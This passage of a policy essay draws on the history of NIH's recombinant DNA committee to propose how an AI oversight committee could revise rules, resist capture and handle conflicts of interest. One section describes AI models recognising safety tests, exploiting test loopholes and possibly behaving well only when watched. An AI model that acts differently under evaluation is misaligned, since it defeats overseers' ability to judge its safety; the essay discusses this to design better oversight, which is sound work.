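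The condition could apply to every model the company builds, as NIH's rule applied to all recombinant DNA research at a university, or only to the models the government buys. The broad version would be open to legal challenge. In 2021 and 2022 several courts blocked an order that federal contractors vaccinate their staff, finding that it probably exceeded the president's power over purchasing. The narrow version is legally safer and would still help the public when the company sells much the same model to everyone, but it would miss models that a company uses only internally. The government would also have to be willing to go without a good model if the developer refused the condition, which may be difficult for a defence agency.

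Since 2024 the National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power for AI. It could attach safety conditions to that access, and academics would accept them for the same reason biologists accepted NIH's. Frontier developers have their own data centres or rent them from other companies, so they would lose nothing by not taking part. They would be more likely to accept conditions on things that are harder to buy elsewhere, such as restricted scientific data or federal land for a data centre. But a company that had already built on the land would have less reason to accept new conditions.

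A state can regulate companies that take no public money, as Cambridge did within its city limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. A state could add a review committee, and California is well placed to do so because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

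The main danger to this approach is that Congress could override the state laws. Companies have good reason to ask for that, since they would prefer one set of rules to fifty. But the same preference led biotechnology companies to cooperate with NIH. State laws may therefore be useful partly because they make a federal system more attractive to the industry, provided Congress does not override them before replacing them.

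In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let a US government institute test their new models before and after release. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models also relies on voluntary access, though the government's use of export controls on AI models that month may have made companies less willing to refuse. Such agreements are quick to set up and let reviewers gain experience before Congress acts.

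Fear of lawsuits could make companies keep to such an agreement, as it did in biotechnology, if courts came to treat the committee's standards as the normal precautions of a careful developer. The NIH Guidelines had the advantage of no rival standard, whereas AI companies write their own safety policies and can cite those instead. A voluntary system is also least reliable when a review would delay an important product, which could be true of nearly every review in frontier AI. Advanced Genetic Sciences voluntarily asked NIH for approval but also ran an unauthorised test on its roof.

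Of the four options, state law comes closest to the power NIH had over universities in the 1970s, because a company can't escape it by giving up a benefit. Procurement is the best option that needs no new legislation, and it would work better if federal agencies adopted the same conditions, as they did with the NIH Guidelines.

An advisory committee's rules can bind private companies even if the committee has no enforcement powers. US law requires laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, whoever funds them. The programme that oversees these laboratories uses the NIH Guidelines as one of its references, according to a laboratory director quoted by Marsico. Hammond notes that this makes the Guidelines mandatory, at least in theory, for private laboratories that NIH could not reach through its grants. An AI committee could likewise write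 standards and leave it to a legislature to require developers to follow them.

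## Could an AI committee revise its rules as this one did?

An AI committee could copy the procedure NIH used to revise its Guidelines, but it would have to work faster and be more willing to tighten the rules. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee mostly relaxed rules about a bacterium that stayed the same while scientists learned more about it. AI models become more capable with each generation, and some can distinguish tests from real use.

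### One rule, from 1976 to 1981

The containment rules for *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, changed more than most. In 1976 a researcher who wanted to clone a random mixture of bird DNA in K-12 needed a P3 laboratory and a specially weakened version of the strain. NIH had few data to justify such requirements. It admitted in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that confidence in the Guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists". The scientists assumed that containment would make an escape very unlikely, and that an escaped organism would probably do no serious harm.

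Fredrickson recalls that the Guidelines needed revising within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he had chosen guidelines over formal regulations partly because they would be easier to change. He had also avoided a formal revision procedure because he feared it would slow NIH down, so officials had no agreed way to make even minor changes.

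The first important evidence came from experts on infection, who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review old and new data on the bacterium. By Talbot's account, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. A bacterium needs a combination of traits to cause an epidemic, and K-12 had lost several of them during decades in the laboratory. The committee's draft revision came out that September.

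The final version, in December 1978, lowered containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a 2025 history, says this version included recommendations from a meeting with European biologists at Ascot, England. The final version also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to show why they were necessary.

Scientists at Falmouth had reached a consensus, but NIH also wanted a direct test of whether K-12 could carry a dangerous gene into an animal. Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, led the experiment, which opponents had tried to stop in court. They used polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents. The team put the complete viral DNA into weakened K-12, then fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. If the virus had begun to multiply, the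 mice would have produced antibodies against it. None of the mice given living bacteria became infected with polyoma. Injecting purified recombinant DNA did cause infection when it contained two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end.

A negative result like this is only convincing if the test could have detected an infection. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) gave animals the viral DNA alone in a companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, but a thousandth of a microgram or less was still typically enough. Animals that swallowed microgram amounts stayed uninfected. The mice were therefore a sensitive test for injected DNA but a much less sensitive one for swallowed DNA.

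Grist describes a critique of these experiments by the historian Susan Wright, who studied the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant conceded that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, which is hard to reconcile with the published results. The criticism of the design is fair if anyone used the experiment to show that recombinant DNA research in general was safe. It is weaker if the results were used only for a rule about K-12, since K-12 was then the right strain to test.

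In September 1979 a divided committee voted to exempt most work with E. coli K-12 from the Guidelines. Opponents pointed out that supposedly disabled strains had survived in people better than expected. Nobody had yet tested whether the strains passed genes to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that dominate the human gut.

Fredrickson gave each side twenty minutes to argue, then chose a compromise. Most K-12 work would stay under the Guidelines but need only P1, the lowest level of physical containment. An NIH safety specialist had told him that the higher levels added nothing essential for a gut bacterium. People mainly catch such bacteria by swallowing them, so it was more important to stop workers from sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, which NIH had already banned at P1. Fredrickson also planned to send universities P1 stickers for their laboratory doors.

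The new rule took effect in January 1980. Johnson records that NIH exempted K-12 work in July 1981, after representatives of the local biosafety committees asked for the change. NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6* shows that K-12 stayed on the exempt list in later versions. A bird DNA experiment that needed a P3 laboratory in 1976 could go ahead in 1981 without any containment level set by NIH.

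An AI committee should copy the intermediate step. Fredrickson relaxed the most expensive requirement first and kept the work under local supervision for another 18 months, so NIH could have reversed the change fairly easily if something had gone wrong.

### The attempt to make the Guidelines voluntary

By 1981 some biologists wanted to relax the rules much further. In April the committee discussed a proposal by two of them, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice. The proposal would have reduced physical containment for most permitted experiments and abolished all penalties.

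The committee asked a working group to examine the idea. The group met twice that summer and rejected a voluntary code, but was willing to drop the detailed rules on who should sit on local committees. In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the committee amended and NIH published on 4 December. This version was more permissive in one respect, because it replaced the bans on certain experiments with warnings, such as one against giving bacteria toxin genes they didn't already have.

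Three days later NIH published a rival proposal from Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group and had argued against the K-12 exemption in 1979. Her proposal would keep the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still require NIH or a local committee to review some experiments in advance. In February 1982 the committee backed it by 17 votes to 3, and NIH adopted it in April.

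The committee abandoned its own published proposal within about two months. This suggests the notice period was more than a formality, since it gave members a worked-out alternative to vote for. Paul Berg had supported the voluntary version but still wanted the committee to continue, to watch for new dangers.

Gottesman's version also separated how strict a rule should be from whether anyone has to follow it. NIH could keep exempting harmless experiments while retaining the power to impose stricter conditions later. An AI committee would need that power more than NIH did, because a company used to a voluntary code would probably resist a binding one just when a new model made it necessary.

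### Faster routes for gene therapy

The committee also had to change how it reviewed individual gene therapy trials. As NIH explained in 1996, every trial originally went through a specialist subcommittee and then the full committee before the director approved it. NIH merged the two bodies in 1992 and then added three shortcuts.

| Year | Trials that qualified | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Trials with a single patient | Members could review the plan in writing between quarterly meetings |
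| 1994 | Types of trial that the committee had reviewed routinely and found to pose no significant risk | Several members reviewed the plan in writing, and NIH's recombinant DNA office approved it |
| 1995 | Trials with no new delivery method or target disease | The committee did not review the plan, and the FDA alone approved it |

The 1995 shortcut began outside the committee. According to NIH (1995), a national task force on AIDS drugs held an open meeting in July 1994 to identify barriers to new treatments and recommended that NIH and the FDA combine their reviews. NIH published a proposal in February 1995, the committee endorsed it in March, and NIH announced its decision in April.

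An AI committee could use written reviews for a minor update to a model it had already examined. The developer would have to show that the update was minor by repeating the tests that led to the original decision, because a new version number, or the lack of one, would be weak evidence of how much the model had changed.

The second shortcut is riskier for AI. The committee could recognise a familiar type of gene therapy trial by its virus, dose and patients. Two AI models can have similar designs and very different abilities, so a clean record for one is weaker evidence about the next. Even if a written review is enough, at least one member should be able to call for a full meeting.

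### A definition that lasted fifty years

NIH was much slower to change what the Guidelines covered. From 1976 they applied to experiments involving recombinant DNA, and NIH later added synthetic genetic material. Coverage therefore depended mainly on the technique rather than the danger. The Guidelines could cover a laboratory altering a harmless plant but not one growing a natural virus that killed people, though other safety rules might apply to the virus work.

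Exemptions corrected part of this problem by freeing safe experiments, such as those in *E. coli* K-12, from the rules. But an exemption can't extend the rules to a danger that the definition leaves out. The Scientist's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* reported that new ways of working with DNA were already outpacing the committee's original charter, yet the basic definition was still in place when the committee closed in 2019.

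NIH now proposes to change it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover biohazards generally. Research would come under the policy if it posed a known or potential risk to human health and involved at least one of the following:

- natural microbes that cause human disease
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, apart from plants
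- toxins, prions and similar proteins
- cells or organisms, apart from plants, that contain any of these

The draft also broadens the meaning of genetic modification to include changes that researchers produce by growing a virus through repeated generations, or by exposing an organism to chemicals or radiation. Those methods can make a microbe more dangerous without recombinant DNA.

The draft would also relax some rules, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). One member of a local committee could approve certain low-risk experiments alone, which the Guidelines do not allow. Local committees could lower containment for moderately risky microbes without asking NIH, and for more dangerous ones if NIH had already approved a lower level for the same work. But for a new or emerging microbe with no established containment level, a local committee would have to wait for NIH to set one.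 NIH's definition of a novel organism explicitly includes one made by synthetic biology together with AI.

These are sensible changes, but they have taken a long time. NIH began the revision in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions and considered more than 200 comments before it published the draft. A year after the revision began, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the draft as open for comment. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH published the final text, so the new rules could not have applied before April 2027.

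The old definition had the advantage of being easy to apply. A biologist always knows whether an experiment joins DNA from two sources, whereas people can argue for months about whether it is dangerous. The closest equivalent for AI is a threshold based on the computing power a developer uses to train a model. It is fairly easy to check, but it could go out of date much faster than the definition of recombinant DNA did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to answer. Two models with the same initial training could therefore pose very different risks.

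An AI committee could use computing power as a first filter but should also cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, however its developer built it. It should have to reconsider the filter every year. Without a fixed date, members could spend all their time on exemptions and never ask what the filter misses, as the recombinant DNA committee seems to have done.

### Could it keep up with new models?

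AI companies may release new models faster than a committee on NIH's timetable could change its rules, for example if the leading developers together release one every two weeks.

Proposals to change the NIH Guidelines required 30 days' notice, and the committee met every three months. A proposal that just missed the deadline therefore waited about four months for a vote, while one that arrived at a random point in the cycle waited 11 weeks on average. About nine new AI models would appear in four months, and five or six in 11 weeks.

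The official still had to decide after the vote. The table below shows how long four rule changes took, and how many new models would appear in the same time if one were released every two weeks.

| Change | Start | Decision | Time taken | New models at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full revision of the Guidelines | Draft published, September 1977 | December 1978 | 15 months | 32 |
| Most K-12 work moved to P1 | Committee vote, September 1979 | January 1980 | 21 weeks | 10 |
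| Guidelines revised but kept mandatory | Gottesman's proposal published, December 1981 | April 1982 | 19 weeks | 10 |
| Routine gene therapy trials left to the FDA | Proposal published, February 1995 | April 1995 | 11 weeks | 6 |

These numbers may exaggerate the problem, because the real pace could be slower and a good rule does not have to change with every model. The NIH Guidelines set containment by type of experiment, so they covered thousands of experiments that nobody had thought of when the committee wrote the rules. An AI committee could similarly write conditional rules. For example, a rule might require certain safeguards before the release of any model that passed a certain test of skill at cyberattacks. It would then apply to new models without a vote.

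Many developers already make conditional promises of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. A committee could set a common framework, making it harder for a company to move a threshold shortly before one of its models crossed it.

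Conditional rules still fail when a model does something that nobody thought to test for. The committee would then need a way to act within days. Its chair could propose a temporary restriction, which the responsible official could impose at once. The restriction would lapse unless the full committee endorsed it at a public meeting within, say, 30 days, and it would become permanent only after the usual notice and comment. Outsiders would briefly have less say than they had under the NIH procedure.

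Proposals to relax a rule can wait for the ordinary procedure, because the company could not undo a release that turned out to be a mistake. If the model is safe, the committee could still approve it a few weeks late. The wait should have a limit, since a delay would cost the company money and might keep a useful product from the public.

### Rules that have to become stricter

NIH did sometimes add rules. In April 1980 it issued containment recommendations for large-scale work, just as companies were preparing to manufacture drugs in bacteria. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH exempted experiments and gave more work to local committees while it extended the Guidelines to gene therapy and environmental releases.

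These additions dealt with new activities and did not raise containment for experiments the committee had already judged safe. The committee rarely had reason to raise it, because further evidence about K-12 mostly confirmed the earlier evidence. The committee also sometimes declined to add a rule. In June 1982, for example, it decided against banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, on the grounds that the international treaty of 1972 already covered it.

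The steady relaxation would have been reasonable even for a fully independent committee, though some critics saw it as a sign of capture. The K-12 used in 1981 was essentially the same organism the Falmouth experts had discussed in 1977, so four years of safe experience with it was evidence of its safety. Safe experience with an AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

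An AI committee should therefore relax a rule only for a particular model at its current level of ability, and the relaxation should expire when a developer makes the model substantially more capable. NIH's draft policy would similarly limit a laboratory's approval to three years at most and require a new review for any change that might affect safety. The principle is sound, though three years is far too long for frontier AI.

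The committee should also be careful about copying the 1978 shift in the burden of proof. After Falmouth, it made sense to ask opponents of K-12 research to justify special precautions. But the developer of a new frontier model should have to show that the model needs no extra safeguards, because the developer has the model and most of the evidence. There is a precedent for this. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

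An AI committee should be able to relax its rules as well as tighten them, for instance when software companies have fixed the weaknesses that a model could exploit. If it could only tighten them, it would burden old models long after better ones had become freely available. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. NIH's experience shows that a committee can start with strict rules and later withdraw them.

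Tightening AI rules would still be politically harder than relaxing the NIH Guidelines was. Most researchers welcomed each relaxation because it saved them time and money. A company that has already built its business on a model has a strong reason to fight a stricter rule, and its customers may take its side. Conditional rules help here too, because companies will know about the stricter requirement before they have a product to defend.

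### When a model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a bacterium, might behave well because it suspects that it is in a safety experiment. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Suppose a model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in nearly every safety test. That wouldn't prove that the suspicion made it behave better. If it were just as suspicious in ordinary use, it might behave just as well there, but the committee could not assume this.

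The uncertainty weakens good results more than bad ones. If a model breaks into another computer during a test, the committee knows the model can do this and will in at least some circumstances. If the model refuses, the committee can't be sure that it would also refuse a real user. The committee could therefore tighten a rule because of a bad result alone, but it should need more than a good result to loosen one.

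The polyoma study suggests a partial remedy. Its companion study with viral DNA showed that an infection would show up in the mice. Testers could train a model to misbehave in a known way, mix it with ordinary models and see whether the safety test exposes it. If the test misses the planted model, the committee should not rely on that test to clear others. Catching it would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a more capable model might hide its behaviour better.

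The committee could also ask for evidence from real use. A developer could release a model to a small group of customers, monitor it and compare the results with those from the safety tests. A large difference would suggest that the tests were misleading, and the committee could block a wider release. This resembles what NIH did with K-12 in 1980, when it lowered containment but kept the work under local supervision. This approach is riskier with AI because the first users could come to harm, so the committee should accept it only for models whose worst likely failure people could contain.

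Finally, an AI committee should keep testing after it has relaxed a rule. NIH had already started to lower containment requirements when it adopted a formal programme of risk experiments in September 1979, so it was checking a decision it had partly made. It published updates to the programme over the next few years. An AI committee could repeat its main tests on every major model, with new questions each time because the old ones may be in the model's training data.

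## Was the committee captured by the scientists it reviewed?

Scientists largely decided which questions the committee considered, but there is little evidence that they pushed it into decisions that harmed the public. NIH's position is harder to defend, because it funded the research it oversaw and alerted leading scientists to bills that would have imposed tougher controls. An AI committee would have worse conflicts of interest, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

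### What would count as capture

An oversight body is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it oversees. A decision that pleases researchers doesn't prove capture, because dropping a pointless rule benefits the public too. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted to bring this about.

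By that standard, scientists captured the committee if they got it to relax rules further than the evidence justified. But a committee that judges every case fairly can still serve its own field if the field chose the cases, so it matters who set the agenda and which questions never reached the committee.

### Who set the agenda

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), a study of American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, the historian Susan Wright argues that Asilomar set the pattern by treating genetic engineering as a technical problem and assuming that biomedical researchers should be central to solving it. The committee's first meeting fits her argument. Fredrickson records that the committee adopted the provisional statement that scientists at Asilomar had agreed on only the day before, making it the interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Sheldon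 Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board, similarly describes how a broad debate about genetic engineering narrowed to a dispute over containment.

The charge that the committee kept to a narrow agenda is largely right for the 1970s, when it focused on containment. Biologists could speak with most authority about containment, and a containment problem usually has a solution that lets the research continue, unlike the question of whether anyone should develop the technology at all. The agenda later broadened, and by 1985 a working group made up mostly of non-scientists had drafted a public position on genetic changes that patients could pass on to their children.

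Scientists from other fields complained too. Martin Alexander, a Cornell agronomist who advised the Environmental Protection Agency, compared NIH's reliance on molecular biologists to letting the chemical industry decide whether it causes any problems. The ice-minus case partly supports his complaint. The committee unanimously backed the outdoor test, and the appeals court then faulted NIH for failing to consider how the bacteria might spread, which is a question for ecologists. The omission looks more like a gap in expertise than a favour to the applicant, but the applicant would have benefited either way.

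### NIH's double role

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH should not regulate research it paid for. According to the National Library of Medicine, he saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest and a threat to the freedom of science. These objections involve opposite risks, since a funder might go easy on its grant holders or use its money to control them. Other prominent biologists, including James Watson and David Baltimore, wanted NIH to write the rules so that every laboratory would follow the same predictable standard.

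In his memoir, Fredrickson says he was responsible for both protecting the public and furthering the research. He writes that NIH and the committee set out to win society's acceptance of the technology while "keeping the science moving cautiously forward". That is a reasonable aim for a research agency, but an official trying to win acceptance for a technology is not a neutral judge of its risks.

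The two jobs came into conflict in early 1977, when Congress was considering laws to regulate the research. On 23 February, by Fredrickson's own account, NIH invited leading scientists to read selected passages of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. A bitter public forum two weeks later ended their remaining indifference, and scientific organisations soon appealed strongly to Congress. NIH stood to lose control of the rules under some of these bills, and its grant holders would have faced the penalties, so it had more at stake than a regulator simply consulting the people a law would affect.

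NIH was open to some legislation. A committee of federal agencies that met at NIH concluded that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to all research nationwide, and Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and most modest bill. The bill's main purpose was to override local rules, and its provisions were temporary. NIH was therefore willing to see companies regulated under a law that also protected its scientists from regulation by city councils.

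The committee's members also depended on NIH. Hammond argues that the experts NIH appointed generally relied on its grants for their own work or worked at universities that did. He extends the criticism to social scientists. At least two of those appointed to NExTRAC, the successor committee, had government funding to study the social side of projects to develop gene drives, which are engineered genes designed to spread through wild populations.

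LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, defends the arrangement in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He says it worked despite the conflict partly because the committee met in public, Fredrickson briefed its members but left them independent, and its membership became broader in 1978. His other main reason, which is harder for critics to answer, is that researchers followed the rules because they feared losing federal grants. NIH's grant money created the conflict, but it also let NIH enforce the rules. Without a new statute, an independent body could not have enforced its rules, even if they were better.

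NIH's record on punishment is mixed. In 1980 Fredrickson asked a group of NIH employees to investigate Martin Cline, the researcher who had attempted gene transfer in Italy and Israel without permission. He imposed the harsh penalties they recommended, which affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years. But NIH never cut off a university's recombinant DNA funding, and Hammond calls the threat of doing so "closer to a joke" for institutions whose professors sit on NIH's own committees.

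### One vote, two readings

In September 1979, a divided committee voted to exempt most *E. coli* K-12 work from the Guidelines. The vote is a good test of the charge of capture because the two sides interpret it so differently. Wright calls the proposal behind it the first move towards "dismantling" NIH's controls. Fredrickson describes it as one step in an orderly relaxation, which he himself slowed by keeping the work under the Guidelines at the lowest level of containment.

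Wallace Rowe and Allan Campbell proposed relaxing the rules. Rowe had also led NIH's polyoma experiment, so he had helped produce the evidence before making the proposal. Three committee members were among those who wrote to Fredrickson in protest. One opponent cited a critique in *Nature* to argue that the polyoma results suggested danger. A new member of NIH's own recombinant DNA office wrote a long analysis arguing that the minority was right. Fredrickson thought this was proper, but he was annoyed to receive the analysis before he had a full account of the decision.

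The majority probably went further than the evidence then allowed, since nobody had tested whether K-12 passed genes to the main bacteria of the human gut. That doesn't establish capture, because the infection experts who met at Falmouth in 1977 had given the members an honest reason to think K-12 harmless, and scientists voted on both sides. The evidence does show that the committee needed someone above it who would listen to the losing side. Rowe's double role was also avoidable, because someone else could have proposed the change.

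Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, makes a broader claim than capture by biologists. She argues that social interests, rather than solutions to technical problems, settled the dispute. She counts scientists among those interests, along with governments, multinational companies, genetic engineering firms and sections of the public.

Her comparison with Britain is a useful check on this explanation because Britain's equivalent committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, included trade union representatives who spoke for laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978, then became similar again as pressure for deregulation and worries about foreign competition overcame the unions' reservations. So the choice of members made a difference for a time, but it did not stop the relaxation. Wright's explanation fits these facts, but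 so does a simpler one, that the new evidence about K-12 reached both countries in the same years and persuaded people in both.

Capture explains the February 1982 vote less well, because the committee kept the Guidelines mandatory even though Paul Berg and David Baltimore had supported a voluntary code. A sceptic could reply that binding federal rules protected researchers from stricter local ones, which Baltimore himself had warned about. But if scientists' interests can explain both keeping the rules and dropping them, no decision could count as evidence against capture.

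### How independent were the public members?

Fredrickson had reservations about adding lay members in 1978 because he feared they could not fully assess the science. According to the National Library of Medicine, he changed his mind when he saw that the lay members, under a new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, helped to calm the political tension. This is praise for their effect on public opinion and is little evidence of whether they changed any decisions.

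Determined critics, including Krimsky, got seats on the committee. They could question the experts in public and put their dissent on the record, which probably made it easier for Fredrickson to stop short of a full exemption in 1979, but they could not outvote the majority. Public members in a minority can therefore expose capture more easily than prevent it, and they depend on an official or a legislature to act on what they expose.

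The local biosafety committees are more worrying. Hammond writes that the outside members are "perhaps" most often retired bioscience professors from the same institution, and that they are unlikely to challenge their former colleagues. He gives no figures, so the practice could be common or fairly rare. NIH could easily find out, since institutions already send it lists of their committee members. It could publish each outside member's past employers and count how many had worked for the institution they were meant to oversee.

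A better safeguard is to give someone outside the institution a say in choosing members. Cambridge's 1977 ordinance required each institution's committee to include at least one outside member approved by the city. A university could still propose a friendly candidate, but it had to persuade a city government that answered to voters.

### Moving review out of the funding agency

Even Walters, who thought NIH's double role had worked reasonably well, saw good theoretical arguments for ending it. He suggested that future committees might report to a cabinet secretary or an independent agency. Hammond wants an independent federal agency too, with legal power over private laboratories and a public review body that would take cases from local committees. He thinks even small fines and short suspensions would change how institutions behave if the agency actually imposed them.

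The most detailed version of the idea comes from the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) propose an agency that would report to the president and be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. Its rules would cover all high-risk research in the US, whoever paid for it. An internal panel would review work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, and the agency would publish its reasons as far as privacy, trade secrets and security allowed. Researchers could appeal to a board that included outside experts.

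The proposal by Snyder and colleagues deals with NIH's conflict more thoroughly than with the local one. Research institutions would still review much of the other work that someone could misuse, and the authority could overrule them only in extreme circumstances. This would spare the authority many routine cases but leave many decisions with the applicant's colleagues. The proposal would also put the staff who advise laboratories in a separate office from the staff who regulate them, to encourage laboratories to collaborate.

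The Risky Research Review Act, a narrower proposal that Senator Rand Paul introduced in Congress in 2024 and again in 2025, would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board. Federal agencies could not fund high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval. If both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The White House's July 2026 policy on dangerous biology already requires independent review of some doubtful projects, but a later president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

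The board would take the final decision away from the agency that wants to fund the project. Unlike the Scowcroft authority, it would have no say over private research. Neither plan would end the dependence that Hammond describes, because most experts on dangerous pathogens would still need federal grants.

### Who could judge AI independently?

In AI, the money that could bias reviewers comes mainly from companies. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Many who stay in universities depend on companies for computing power, research funding or special access to models. A company could withdraw any of these from a critic, just as NIH could have withdrawn a grant.

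Biotechnology went through a milder version of this change. In the mid-1980s Krimsky identified 393 academic scientists with formal ties to biotechnology firms. At least 48 of them, about one in eight, had recently served on an NIH advisory committee or grant review panel. He did not count members of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee separately, so his figures are evidence about the field rather than the committee's decisions. Krimsky worried less about any one scientist's contract than about a field running out of experts without industry ties. His example was the 1969 oil leak off Santa Barbara. When California sued the oil companies, university petroleum engineers declined to testify because they did not want to lose industry grants and consulting work.

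Industry also influences AI policy by shaping the agenda. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 advocacy and 10 the capture of academics. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Interviews like these show what informed people worry about, but can't measure how often companies succeed. Still, agenda-setting, the experts' most common answer, is also the best-supported part of the case against the biologists.

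The US government has already tried an AI advisory board with developers as members. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member board on AI safety and security that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, as well as academics and civil rights leaders. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025, so the board left little record to judge it by. The board advised on the use of AI in services such as power and transport. The same membership would be indefensible on a committee that recommended whether to release a particular model, since most of the chief executives would be judging either their own product or a rival's.

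An AI committee would need stricter rules than federal advisory committees usually have.

| | Usual federal practice | Rule for an AI committee |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Members keep their outside jobs and may receive a modest fee | Voting members take no pay, shares or research money from a frontier developer, and the government pays them properly |
| Recusal | Members avoid matters that affect their finances, but agencies can grant waivers | No waivers for a financial interest in a frontier developer |
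| Access | Members rely mainly on what applicants submit | Government staff test the model themselves |

The recusal rule matters because federal ethics law often lets a committee member help write general rules that affect their employer, provided the employer is affected only as part of a wider class. The official guidance gives the example of a drug company chemist who helps set standards for AIDS vaccine trials while the company develops such a vaccine. This is tolerable in an industry with many firms, but frontier AI has so few that a general rule can be worth billions of dollars to each.

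Strict rules on financial interests would shrink the pool of candidates. Former employees of AI companies would be some of the best, but they often hold shares that they can't easily sell, and they couldn't join until they had sold them. The EU has accepted a similarly smaller pool, as its AI Act requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider. The US government would also have to pay well enough to attract people who could earn far more in industry.

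An AI committee can call company engineers as witnesses and question them at length without giving them a vote. Some people would argue that denying them a vote loses the best knowledge. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment made a similar case for biotechnology in 1984, when it suggested that scientists with ties to both universities and companies might be more objective because they understood both research and development. Krimsky replied that wide experience was valuable but that a financial stake added nothing to it, and hearing engineers only as witnesses follows that distinction.

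Independent members are of little use if they see only what a company chooses to show them. Government staff should run their own tests, and academics on the committee should get their access to models through the government, so that no company can punish them by cutting it off. The committee would also need some independence from the government's interests. The Commerce Department houses the federal centre that tests AI models and also promotes American technology abroad, and the Defense Department buys frontier models. Placing the committee in either department would bring back a form of NIH's double role.

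Most biologists wanted their committee to impose fewer restrictions, but AI companies' interests may differ. A large developer could welcome an expensive safety test because smaller rivals couldn't afford it, so a stricter rule wouldn't prove that an AI review body is independent. For each major rule, the review body should publish which companies asked for it and which would bear the cost.

An AI committee should also let outsiders put questions on its agenda, as NIH did from 1979. It could go further and let its public members choose one subject for each meeting, with staff time to investigate it. Those members would still lose some votes, but the companies could no longer keep a question off the agenda.

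## Why did the committee lose its role once the FDA regulated the same trials?

The committee lost its role mainly because the FDA had legal power to stop a gene therapy trial and the committee did not. Once both reviewed the same plans, the committee's review looked like extra paperwork. NIH stopped approving individual trials in 1997 and ended the committee's reviews of them in 2019. The FDA never took over the public discussion of those trials. The committee's successor, NExTRAC, dealt only with broader topics and held its last meeting in September 2025.

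### Two reviews of the same trial

By 1996 an investigator had to describe a planned trial twice. NIH required answers to the committee's long list of questions in Appendix M of the Guidelines. The FDA required an investigational new drug application, the file of manufacturing details, animal results and trial plans that a developer must submit before testing an unlicensed drug in people. NIH also required investigators to send Appendix M to the FDA, which did not accept it in place of its own application. In November 1996, Andra Miller of the FDA's gene therapy branch wrote to NIH, asking it to drop this requirement and look into a single format for both agencies. Her letter appears in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee; Meeting* (1997).

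The two reviews overlapped most on safety, since both covered the virus, the dose and the animal data. They differed in other ways.

| | The committee | The FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Outside scientists and public members | Agency staff |
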